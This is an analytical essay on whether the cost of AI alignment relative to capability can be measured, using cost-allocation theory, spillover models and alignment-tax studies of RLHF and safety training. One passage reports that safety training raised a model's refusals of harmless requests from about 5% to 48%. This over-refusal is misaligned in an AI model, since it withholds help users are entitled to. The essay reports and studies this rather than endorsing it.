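Marshall had another method for cases where the producer can vary the proportions. English farmers, for instance, bred sheep that gave more meat but somewhat less wool. The marginal cost of one product is then what the producer would save by making slightly less of it and the same amount of the other. An AI developer could likewise ask how much it would save by aiming for slightly less alignment at the same level of capability.

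Marginal cost is a real quantity, but it covers only the last small piece of work. If most alignment problems were cheap to fix and the last few were very expensive, the marginal cost would be high but the total could still be modest. Marshall didn't think his method covered every case. Many businesses use the same plant, technical skill and organization for several products, and he wrote that there is "seldom any rule of nature" for dividing those costs. AI developers likewise use the same chips, engineers and much of the same software for both alignment and capability work.

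### Interacting causes

The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas went further in two studies for the American Accounting Association. According to Callen's *Financial Cost Allocations* (1977), he held that financial cost allocations are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no fact about the world could confirm or refute them. He argued that if a firm's assets earn money only by working together, no unique amount is attributable to each one, so there is no correct way to charge costs against those earnings. In *Matching and incorrigibility*, Grinyer and Kouhy describe the problem as long-standing and unresolved. If Thomas is right, alignment has no well-defined share of the cost of an RLHF run.

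The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He argued that when causes interact, nobody can say how much each contributed to a single outcome. If two men each lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it equally absurd to say how much of a plant's height comes from fertilizer and how much from water.

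When causes don't interact, however, each has a definite share of the effect. *From a Biological Point of View* (1994) gives the example of a particle under both gravity and an electrical force. Its acceleration is the sum of what each force would have produced alone.

Training an AI assistant is more like the mortar case. RLHF would achieve little on a network that hadn't learned language, and a network that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. The assistant's usefulness depends on both kinds of training, and there is no fact about what percentage came from each. Some of a developer's work may serve only one goal, though, and we can count its cost without dividing it.

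Biologists often respond to the problem by dividing variation instead, asking, for example, how much of the difference in height between people comes from differences in their genes. Lewontin objected that the answer holds only for the population they studied, because it depends on which genes and environments are common there. A trait can be entirely heritable in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why, as he pointed out, inborn errors of metabolism can be cured.

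A survey of AI companies would have the same limitation. If every company used identical alignment training, that training would explain none of the differences between their products, even if all of the products would be useless without it. If half the companies stopped using it, it might explain most of the differences, even though its effect on a model would be the same.

Lewontin thought biologists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. A similar table for AI would give the result of each combination of capability work and alignment work. Its entries would be well defined even though the shares are not, and they would be enough to predict the effect of changing one kind of work.

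People can still adopt a rule for assigning shares. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose one for outcomes that have already occurred. Such a rule can be precise and useful, but if Lewontin is right, the shares depend partly on which rule is chosen, and someone can prefer another rule without being wrong about any fact.

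### One set of costs, four ratios

An example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose capability alone would cost 100, alignment alone would cost 60, and a single project that achieves both would cost 130. The single project saves 30 because some of the work serves both goals. Here are four ways to get a difficulty ratio from these costs.

| Rule | Alignment | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
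| Stand-alone costs | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Add alignment last | 130 − 100 = 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Add capability last | 60 | 130 − 60 = 70 | 0.86 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 85 | 0.53 |

Stand-alone costs measure alignment and capability separately, without crediting either for work done on the other. This seems closest to what people mean when they ask which one is harder in itself. The two costs add up to 160, which is more than anyone has to spend, but scaling both down proportionally to total 130 leaves the ratio at 0.60.

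Adding alignment last makes sense for a developer who is going to build capable AI anyway and wants to know how much more work it would take to align it. All the shared work is counted under capability, so alignment appears to take little work. Adding capability last counts the shared work under alignment instead, and would suit someone who had already committed to solving alignment. Callen raised the problem with both rules in a discussion of two interacting investment projects. If neither project has to come first, the order is arbitrary, and so is any allocation based on it.

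The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over the possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating. Alignment adds 60 to the total if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 45. Capability adds 100 or 70, so its share is 85. With only two goals, this is the same as splitting the 30 saved equally between them.

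Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls his own suggestion from 1962 that firms could use Shapley's axioms to assign costs internally. Callen later used the Shapley value to answer Thomas. He stated three conditions for charging projects with depreciation, the loss in value of an asset over time:

- A project that doesn't interact with the rest of the firm gets a charge that depends only on its own costs and revenues.
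- If two projects don't interact with each other, their combined charge is the sum of their separate charges.
- Projects with the same costs and revenues get the same charge.

Callen cited a proof that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three conditions. He concluded that allocations needn't be arbitrary if accountants accept those conditions, but granted that Thomas was probably right if no such rule can be uniquely justified.

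This seems a good defense of the Shapley value as a way for partners to share a bill, but a weaker one of it as a measure of difficulty. Business partners may have equal claims to the money they save by cooperating, but alignment and capability aren't parties to a deal, and it's hard to see why each should be credited with exactly half of the saving. Averaging also makes sense only if either goal could come first. Shubik's original aim was to give managers good incentives, and he noted that an economist who thinks in marginal terms might ask why anyone should assign joint costs at all. That objection seems right for some decisions. A funder who wants to know whether making a system aligned is worth the money needs to know that it costs an extra 30, and can ignore how an accountant would divide the 130.

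Thomas used the term "range of ambiguity" for how much an item's share can vary with the choice of method. In the example, alignment's share can be anything from 30 to 60, provided that neither goal's share exceeds what that goal would require alone. The ratio can therefore be anything from 0.30 to 0.86.

This range depends on how much the shared work saves. The examples below keep the stand-alone costs at 60 and 100 but vary the cost of achieving both.

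| Cost of both | Saving | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 130 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 1.50 |

If working on both problems together saves no work, every rule gives the same ratio. If it saves a little, the ratio is slightly vague but still informative. In the last row, solving capability also solves alignment with no extra work, and the rules give different answers about which problem is harder. So the more entangled the two problems are, the less definite the ratio is. In Callen's own example, the larger project's first-year depreciation is $178 if it comes first and $173 if it comes second, so the order hardly matters there.

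### Whether alignment alone has a cost

Three of the four ratios use the figure of 60 for alignment alone, but it isn't obvious that such a figure exists. Alignment is a property of an AI system, so there is nothing to align unless someone builds a capable system.

One could set the cost of alignment alone at 0, because a world without capable AI has no misaligned capable AI. The stand-alone ratio is then 0 and the Shapley ratio is 15/115, or 0.13. If "alignment alone" has to include the system, it costs the full 130, the stand-alone ratio rises to 1.30, and the Shapley ratio rises to 80/50, or 1.60. Adding capability last then gives no ratio, because capability adds nothing to the cost and we would have to divide by 0.

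Aligning a much weaker system would have a separate cost, but a ratio using that cost would compare the alignment of one system with the capability of another.

A better attempt treats alignment alone as a body of knowledge, which researchers might work out before anyone builds advanced AI. Whether that knowledge has a definite stand-alone cost depends partly on what the solution turns out to be. It could have one if the solution is a theory that people can develop by thinking, as at level 8 of the ten-level scale. But if alignment depends on RLHF, scalable oversight or interpretability tools, researchers have to test their methods on capable models. Its cost would then include the cost of building those models, or of having someone else build them.

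The ratio of 0.30 avoids the problem because it uses only the cost of capability alone and the cost of both. Similarly, a builder can say how much wiring adds to the bill for a house, though it makes little sense to ask what the wiring would cost without the house. On Callen's question of which project is the incremental one, the answer is alignment, because it needs a system and the system can exist without it. This order is logical, and the work itself can happen in any order, because the 30 is the difference in total cost between two complete projects.

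If no cost can be assigned to alignment alone, 0.30 is the only one of the four ratios left. It is narrower than "how hard alignment is compared with capability". It measures how much alignment adds to the cost of the capability work a developer is already doing, so it excludes any work useful for alignment that the developer would have done anyway.

### How much spillover a ratio can tolerate

In the cost example, a project either achieves each goal or ignores it. In practice, developers do some work on each goal, and work on one may affect the other. A simple linear model shows when the ratio of efforts is still well defined.

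Let x be the effort that developers label alignment work, and y the effort that they label capability work. Let A be the amount of alignment the project needs and C the amount of capability. We choose the units so that one unit of alignment work produces one unit of alignment, and likewise for capability. Each unit of capability work also produces b units of alignment as a side effect, and each unit of alignment work produces g units of capability. To meet both targets exactly, the project needs

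A = x + by and C = y + gx.

Solving these equations gives x = (A − bC)/(1 − bg) and y = (C − gA)/(1 − bg). When we divide one by the other, the term 1 − bg cancels, so

x/y = (A − bC)/(C − gA).

Suppose that A is 50 and C is 100. These figures are invented, as are the values of b and g below.

| b | g | Alignment work (x) | Capability work (y) | x/y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
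| 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 50 | 85 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 31.9 | 90.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With b = 0.2 and g = 0.3, both kinds of work have sizable side effects, but the ratio is still well defined. It falls from 0.50 to 0.35 because capability work now supplies some of the alignment. At b = 0.5, capability work supplies all of it and the ratio is 0. For larger b, the formula gives a negative number because capability work alone produces more alignment than the project needs.

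The ratio also becomes harder to estimate as b approaches 0.5. Raising b from 0 to 0.05 lowers the ratio by a tenth, but raising b from 0.40 to 0.45 cuts the ratio in half. A rough value of b is therefore enough for a useful estimate in the first range but not in the second.

The side effects can also be harmful. If more capable systems are harder to align, b is negative, and setting b = −0.2 and g = 0 raises the ratio to 0.70. If alignment work damages capability, g is negative. With b = 0 and g = −0.3, the damage raises the capability work needed to 115 units, and the ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The damage makes alignment look easier relative to capability because developers count the repairs as capability work.

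The ratio is undefined when bg = 1. If b = 0.5 and g = 2, for example, one unit of alignment work has the same effects as two units of capability work, so the two labels refer to the same activity measured in different units. The project could meet both targets with 50 units of alignment work alone, 100 units of capability work alone, or any mixture in between. The formula gives 0/0, which is right in a sense, because every ratio is possible.

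Even when x/y is definite, it measures something different from the cost ratios. In the row with b = 0.2 and g = 0.3, total effort is 122.3. Capability alone would take 100, so alignment adds 22.3 and the incremental ratio is 0.22, compared with 0.35 for x/y. The 0.35 would help a manager decide how many people to assign to each kind of work, and the 0.22 would help someone decide whether to pursue alignment at all.

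The model gives a definite answer because it assumes that the effects add up, like the two forces on the particle. Of the 50 units of alignment in that row, 31.9 come from alignment work and 18.1 from capability work. If an oversight technique does nothing until an AI model is capable enough to use it, the effects don't add up and this division is meaningless. The values of b and g may also change as the mix of work changes. An estimate from today's projects then might not hold for a project that divides its effort very differently, which is the limitation Lewontin described.

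### Labeling research

Using the spillover model requires deciding which work counts as x and which as y. Richard Ngo, in *Defining alignment research* (2024), argues that the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" are mainly useful for describing AI systems and cause trouble when applied to research.

One rule is to call research alignment work to the extent that it makes AI systems more aligned, and capabilities work to the extent that it makes them more capable. Ngo has three objections to this rule. The first is that research is very hard to sort by its effects, because important discoveries tend to be useful in many ways. Scalable oversight can catch misbehavior, but it may also help produce high-quality training data. Researchers can use interpretability tools to inspect a model, but also to draw more capable behavior out of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied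 the theory of goal-directed agents, kept some of its work secret partly because that work might have advanced capabilities.

Ngo also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, while others defend work on RLHF and language model agents. People applying the rule would therefore label the same work differently depending on how hard they already think alignment is. This is a serious problem for a difficulty ratio, since the labels are supposed to help measure that difficulty.

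Ngo also objects that, for people concerned about AGI, most machine learning research belongs in neither category, because it improves performance in a narrow area and probably won't generalize far. He calls this applications research, and says its existence makes some popular comparisons of the number of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading.

Broad definitions make the overlap even larger. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* defines capabilities work as enhancing what AI systems can do, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and aligned with human values. It lists more than a dozen areas that count as both, including factual accuracy, evaluation, interpretability and better reasoning. Under these definitions, a large part of the field's budget would be a joint cost.

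Ngo's replacement sorts research by whether it aims to improve a model's average behavior or prevent its worst behavior, and by its approach. The three approaches are engineering, which tries to make things work, behaviorist science, which studies how models behave, and cognitivist science, which studies the internal processes behind the behavior. He gives a central example for each combination.

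| Behavior it targets | Engineering | Behaviorist science | Cognitivist science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Scaling | Optimization science | Concept-based interpretability |
| In between | RLHF | Scalable oversight | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Worst | Adversarial robustness | AI control | Agent foundations |

Capabilities research is whatever lies close to the top left corner, such as training larger models, and alignment research is whatever lies close to the bottom right, such as agent foundations. Everything else falls on a spectrum between them.

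This is a sensible guide to which research to encourage, which is what Ngo wants it for, but it doesn't work well as a rule for dividing costs. The table only puts kinds of research in order and doesn't establish that the steps between them are equal. RLHF is one step from the capabilities corner and three from the alignment corner, but that doesn't justify charging a quarter of its cost to alignment. Ngo also calls the exact placement of each field "inherently subjective". For example, he puts adversarial robustness, which tries to make models resist inputs designed to break them, under engineering because the best defenses are fairly crude, although there has been a lot of rigorous science on the subject. A review accompanying the post proposes further dimensions, such as whether research is precise or vague and whether it studies people as well as AI. Each one would require another choice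 about how much weight to give it.

The labels also describe a style of research, and alignment may need work of a different style. If careful RLHF is enough to align advanced AI, much of the work that solves the problem will be near the capabilities end of Ngo's spectrum. A ratio that counted only the bottom right corner would leave that work out of the numerator.

One could instead label work by the researcher's goal, which is often easy to find out by asking. But if a company trained a frontier model mainly so that its staff could study how to align it, the entire training run would count as alignment work. Two companies could do the same work at the same cost and have different ratios because their motives differed.

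Ngo's starting point, that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, is more useful for the ratio than his replacement definitions. It lets us specify a capable system and an equally capable one that is also aligned, then compare what each would cost in total. That comparison gives the 30/100 in the cost example without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular RLHF run was alignment work.

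## Alignment training that also raises capability

To compare the work needed to build a capable system with the work needed to build an equally capable, aligned one, we need to know how alignment training affects capability. The developer has more capability work to do if the training lowers capability, and less if it raises it.

The capability lost to alignment training is usually called the alignment tax. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, writes that the term began as an informal name for the capability lost by making models safe. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest alignment measures did not reduce the performance of large models. Some later definitions rule out a gain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as the phenomenon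 that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no loss of performance to a total loss. But several experiments have found gains, so the definition shouldn't specify whether performance falls or rises.

### RLHF from InstructGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early large test. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the models' outputs. They trained each model to imitate the examples, then used the rankings for RLHF.

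The contractors preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. However, reinforcement learning lowered scores on some standard benchmarks of reading comprehension, French-to-English translation, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

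Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. This raised the continuation score above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation scores remained lower. The added training was capability training, but it was needed only because of the alignment training, so it's unclear whether it counts toward alignment difficulty or capability difficulty.

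They also reported how much computation each stage used, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in a day at 10^15 calculations a second.

| Stage, for the 175 billion parameter model | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 |
| Imitating the contractors' examples | 4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with the repair mixed in | 60 |

The two later stages add up to 64.9, or 1.8% of pretraining. This figure leaves out the contractors' pay and the researchers' time, so 0.018 is not a difficulty ratio. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, guessed that InstructGPT's full development cost, as a share of GPT-3's, was several times higher than 1.8%. The training also met only a fairly undemanding standard of alignment. InstructGPT still made up facts, and when users asked for toxic text, it produced text that was much more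 toxic than GPT-3's.

A similar experiment at Anthropic found that whether alignment training lowered or raised capability depended on the size of the model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to language models and choose between pairs of responses. In some conversations the workers picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so that the researchers could train against it. The researchers then applied RLHF to models of many sizes and compared them with the originals on seven benchmarks of knowledge, language and common sense.

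RLHF made the small models worse, a loss that Bai and colleagues called a "severe" alignment tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than the originals when the prompt had no examples, and equally well when it included a few worked examples. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming, although the feedback involved no code. Bai and colleagues called these gains alignment bonuses, and warned that studying only small models could mislead people about large ones. They also noted that their feedback came from conversations with the 52 billion parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better than the small ones.

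OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Individual exams moved much more:

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| SAT, math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

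The average supports OpenAI's conclusion that RLHF didn't substantially change GPT-4's capability, at least in this format. Some of the changes on individual exams may be noise, since ten points on a 40-question exam is only four questions. If the differences are real, though, whether RLHF helped or hurt depends on which exam you care about, since scores fell on SAT math and rose on the GRE.

### Safety training on reasoning models

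Researchers have also looked for the tax in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an ordinary model that other researchers had trained to reason. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples and going through them five times. One set of examples had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the other, drawn from a dataset called SafeChain, had long chains of reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three math and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

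| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals removed almost all of the harmful answers, but they left the model worse at math and science than it had been before its reasoning training. The alignment training used very little compute, about ten minutes on eight chips. A developer would have to decide how much money the 31 lost points of accuracy are worth before combining them with the compute in one ratio.

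Reasoning training, in turn, more than tripled the share of harmful answers. In the linear spillover model, this corresponds to a negative b, meaning that capability work creates more alignment work.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable if developers train for reasoning first and safety second, but their results on other models are less consistent. Training a DeepSeek model on SafeChain reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1% and lowered its science score by only one point, from 55.6% to 54.6%. They suspect that the loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model. Another model, LIMO, lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, which is not a tradeoff. Its science score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain's developers had earlier reported that it improved reasoning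 on some benchmarks.

A tax that varies this much with the training examples looks more like a property of the method than of alignment itself, and researchers have been looking for methods that reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning before safety training begins. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes another, which removes the part of each safety update that would disturb the model's handling of general tasks. Young reports that this approach kept losses below 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in math and coding.

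*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to reasoning models. At each training step, the method computes one direction for adjusting the parameters to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety adjustment. Here are the average scores before and after training for three sizes of DeepSeek model.

| Parameters | General score before | General score after | Safety score before | Safety score after |
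|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

On a 671 billion parameter model, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The changes in capability were small and went in both directions, while the gains in safety were large. Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as the drop in reasoning performance and count any gain as zero, so their measure can't show an improvement.

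The general scores in the table reflect both alignment and capability training, because Sun and colleagues trained on math and coding problems at the same time as safety. When they left those problems out, the 7 billion parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on math and 30.1 instead of 33.7 on coding. Some of the capability training was there to offset the effects of the rest, so the table doesn't show that safety training alone would not reduce capability.

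The averages also leave out some of the damage. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Before safety training, a model of this size refused about 5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Afterwards it refused 48%, or 22% if the training included harmless requests for it to answer. If capability includes answering harmless questions about dangerous-sounding subjects, this is a substantial loss that math tests would not detect.

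### What a compute share measures now

The InstructGPT figure of 1.8% was informative because nearly all of the training after pretraining was mainly meant to make the model follow instructions well. Developers have since found many other uses for that stage.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers mostly scaled up pretraining from 2018 to 2023. OpenAI increased it by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then shifted to large amounts of reinforcement learning on pretrained models. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from training after pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a secondhand source from a marketing firm, reports that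 the coding company Cursor used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model.

If that report is right, the ratio of later training to pretraining is more than 1 for Composer 1.5, compared with 0.018 for InstructGPT. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to align InstructGPT, but Cursor sells a coding tool and used the same technique mainly to improve capability, presumably by rewarding code that worked. The higher ratio is therefore not evidence that alignment became over fifty times harder relative to capability.

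Some stages of reinforcement learning aim to improve both capability and alignment. Other training could be sorted by what it rewards, with passed software tests counted as capability and appropriate refusals as alignment. Huang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's description of a second stage of reinforcement learning for its R1 model, which aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". The compute for that stage is shared between the two aims.

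In *SAVeR²* the mixing happens within a single update, because each one adds a safety adjustment to a reasoning adjustment. For one very small update, it is still possible to separate their effects. Let s and r be the two adjustments, each a list with one number per parameter, and let η be the size of the step. Sun and colleagues show that the safety part changes reasoning performance by approximately

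η × (s · r),

where s · r multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. It is positive if the adjustments mostly agree and negative if they mostly conflict. The two effects add up like the gravitational and electrical forces on a particle. Over a whole training run they stop adding up so neatly, because each adjustment depends on where the earlier ones left the model, and the errors in the approximation accumulate. So alignment has a fairly definite share of the effect of one small step, but this doesn't carry over to hundreds of large ones.

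Even the total compute for all training after pretraining depends on what one counts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the costs of an open model by stage. Pretraining took most of the chip-hours, while later training took about nine days and a "non-trivial share" of the compute. Much of that went into finding good settings. In the stage where the model learned to imitate examples, the developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 37,000 chip-hours in total. Counting only the successful run would leave out the other three.

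Reinforcement learning's share of training can also depend on whether it is measured in calculations or money. Chips run further below their top speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends much of the time generating text. For its cost estimates, the research institute Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's top speed and pretraining uses 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a calculation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. If both stages used the same number of calculations, reinforcement learning would take two thirds of the chip time.

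There is little public data to calculate with for the leading companies, and Epoch AI describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin. More disclosure would improve the figure for reinforcement learning as a whole. But to isolate alignment, a company would also have to say what each part of the training rewarded and adopt a rule for counting the parts that served both alignment and capability.

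### Ability and access

To understand the gains and losses from RLHF, it helps to separate what a model can do under the best prompting (its ability) from how reliably an ordinary request gets the model to do it (users' access to that ability).

Ouyang and colleagues give examples of poor access. When they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with several more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 answered the question only about half the time. They say that GPT-3 can do such tasks but needs more careful prompting. Leike says models that have only been pretrained are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you".

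Worked examples in the prompt can improve access without any training. They show the original model what the user wants, so a gain that disappears when both models receive examples was probably a gain in access. The alignment bonus of Bai and colleagues' larger models disappeared in this way. InstructGPT's advantage shrank but didn't disappear. The contractors preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time when GPT-3 had no examples and 71% of the time when it had them.

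The sign of the tax therefore depends on which measure counts as capability.

| What counts as capability | Result | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of response to an ordinary request | Contractors usually preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 | Negative |
| Benchmark score without examples | Bai and colleagues' larger models improved | Negative |
| Benchmark score with examples | The same models stayed level | About zero |
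| Reading comprehension and translation | InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 | Positive |

If capability means what a system can do when it tries, the lower half of the table is more relevant. GPT-3 could in some sense write a story about a frog, but it wasn't trying to do what the user asked, and RLHF mostly fixed that. On this definition, the bonus in the upper half is an improvement in alignment that raises a capability score. A company selling a chatbot might reasonably define capability as what users can get the model to do, since customers benefit only from that. The GPT-4 report points out the same difficulty. It compares exam results only on multiple-choice questions because OpenAI's way of collecting written answers probably favored the model that was better at following instructions.

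Ability also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a program can check the answers. The original model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After alignment training, it solves easy problems 90% of the time but never solves hard ones, because it has stopped producing the unusual answers that occasionally worked. These figures are invented, but Bai and colleagues note that RLHF makes a model's outputs much less varied.

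| Attempts per problem | Original model | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

The training nearly triples the score when the model gets one attempt but halves it when the model gets 200. Both figures are correct, so a definition of ability has to specify how much effort the tester may spend on getting the best out of the model.

This problem is more serious for reinforcement learning on reasoning, where people disagree about whether the training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable. Bai and colleagues raised the question about RLHF in 2022, calling it "perhaps ill-defined", and suggested one way to make it precise. They found that for much of the training, a model's reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from the original model's. One could then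 say that a model in this phase is only becoming more reliable at things it could already do, and that new skills begin where the relation breaks down. This would give a definite boundary, but its location is a guess, and they offer no independent evidence that skills learned after that point are new.

### Young's geometric model

Benchmarks measure the alignment tax after training. Young proposes a geometric model that, if it works, would predict the tax before training. It treats a network's internal state at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Safety is one direction in that space, capability is another, and alignment training moves the point. Training usually includes a penalty for changing the network too much, so the point can move at most a distance B.

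Similarly, suppose you may walk one kilometer across a flat field, where safety is progress north and capability is progress in a direction 60° east of north. If you walk due north, you make one kilometer of progress on safety. You also make half a kilometer of progress on capability without trying to, because the two directions are less than 90° apart.

Let α be the angle between the directions and c the change in capability. According to Young, the most safety that a developer can gain is

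safety gain = c·cos α + sin α·√(B² − c²).

To see why, suppose you walk the full distance B at an angle θ from the capability direction, on the side toward safety. Your progress on capability is c = B cos θ. Your path makes an angle of α − θ with the safety direction, so your progress on safety is B cos(α − θ), which equals B cos θ cos α + B sin θ sin α. Replacing B cos θ with c and B sin θ with √(B² − c²) gives the formula.

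With α = 60° and B = 1, it gives these values. The last column is the slope of the curve, or how much safety changes per unit of extra capability at that point.

| Capability change (c) | Safety gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.65 |

Along the curve, a developer can increase both safety and capability until c = 0.5. Beyond that point, each equal increase in capability reduces safety by more than the last. So even in a model where every quantity has an exact value, there is no single rate of exchange between safety and capability, because the rate depends on the point on the curve.

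### The missing sign in the tax rate

Young does propose a single number, the alignment tax rate. For one capability it is cos² α, the square of the overlap between the two directions. Young writes that at a rate of 0 safety is free, and that at a rate of 1 any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. But squaring removes the sign, so directions that partly agree get the same rate as directions that partly conflict. With B = 1:

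| Angle (α) | Tax rate | Capability change if all movement goes toward safety | Safety gain with capability held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, and a developer who must hold capability constant can gain 0.87 of safety at either angle. But at 60° this constraint only stops capability from rising, which few developers would want. If capability were allowed to rise but not fall, a developer could gain the full 1.00 of safety at 60° and still only 0.87 at 120°.

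Young's equation and description conflict most clearly at α = 0. There the equation becomes safety gain = c, so safety and capability rise together, one for one. Young calls this a "linear tradeoff" and describes angles near zero as the hard case, in which gaining safety means losing nearly as much capability. That description fits 180°, where the equation becomes safety gain = −c.

A more charitable reading draws on cases Young also considers, where the capability is itself dangerous, such as knowing how to make chemical weapons. Removing the danger then means removing the capability, which would be a real tradeoff. But in those cases the safe direction is away from the capability, so the angle between them should be 180°. Young's theory elsewhere allows for a "negative tax", in which a gain in capability adds to safety, so the mistake is in the rate and its description rather than the geometry.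 The formula in *SAVeR²* avoids this mistake by using s · r without squaring it, which distinguishes helpful overlaps from harmful ones.

The squared rate measures something relevant to the difficulty ratio. If a developer moves the point a distance x in the safety direction and y in the capability direction, the total gains are x + y cos α in safety and y + x cos α in capability. These are the equations of the linear spillover model, with b and g both equal to cos α. Young's tax rate is therefore the product bg, and the ratio x/y is undefined when that product is 1. A rate near 1 is a sign that the two kinds of work are becoming hard to tell apart, or that each is undoing the other. The rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how entangled the two are, but a poor measure of how much capability is lost to safety work.

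Young also predicts how the rate changes with model size. Part of the overlap exists because a small network has to fit many unrelated features into too few dimensions, and this part should shrink as networks get wider. The rest comes from the tasks themselves, as when persuasive and manipulative writing both depend on understanding the reader. The shrinking overlap would explain why Bai and colleagues found heavy alignment taxes in small models and none in large ones, but not why the large models improved, because the rate is a square and can't be negative.

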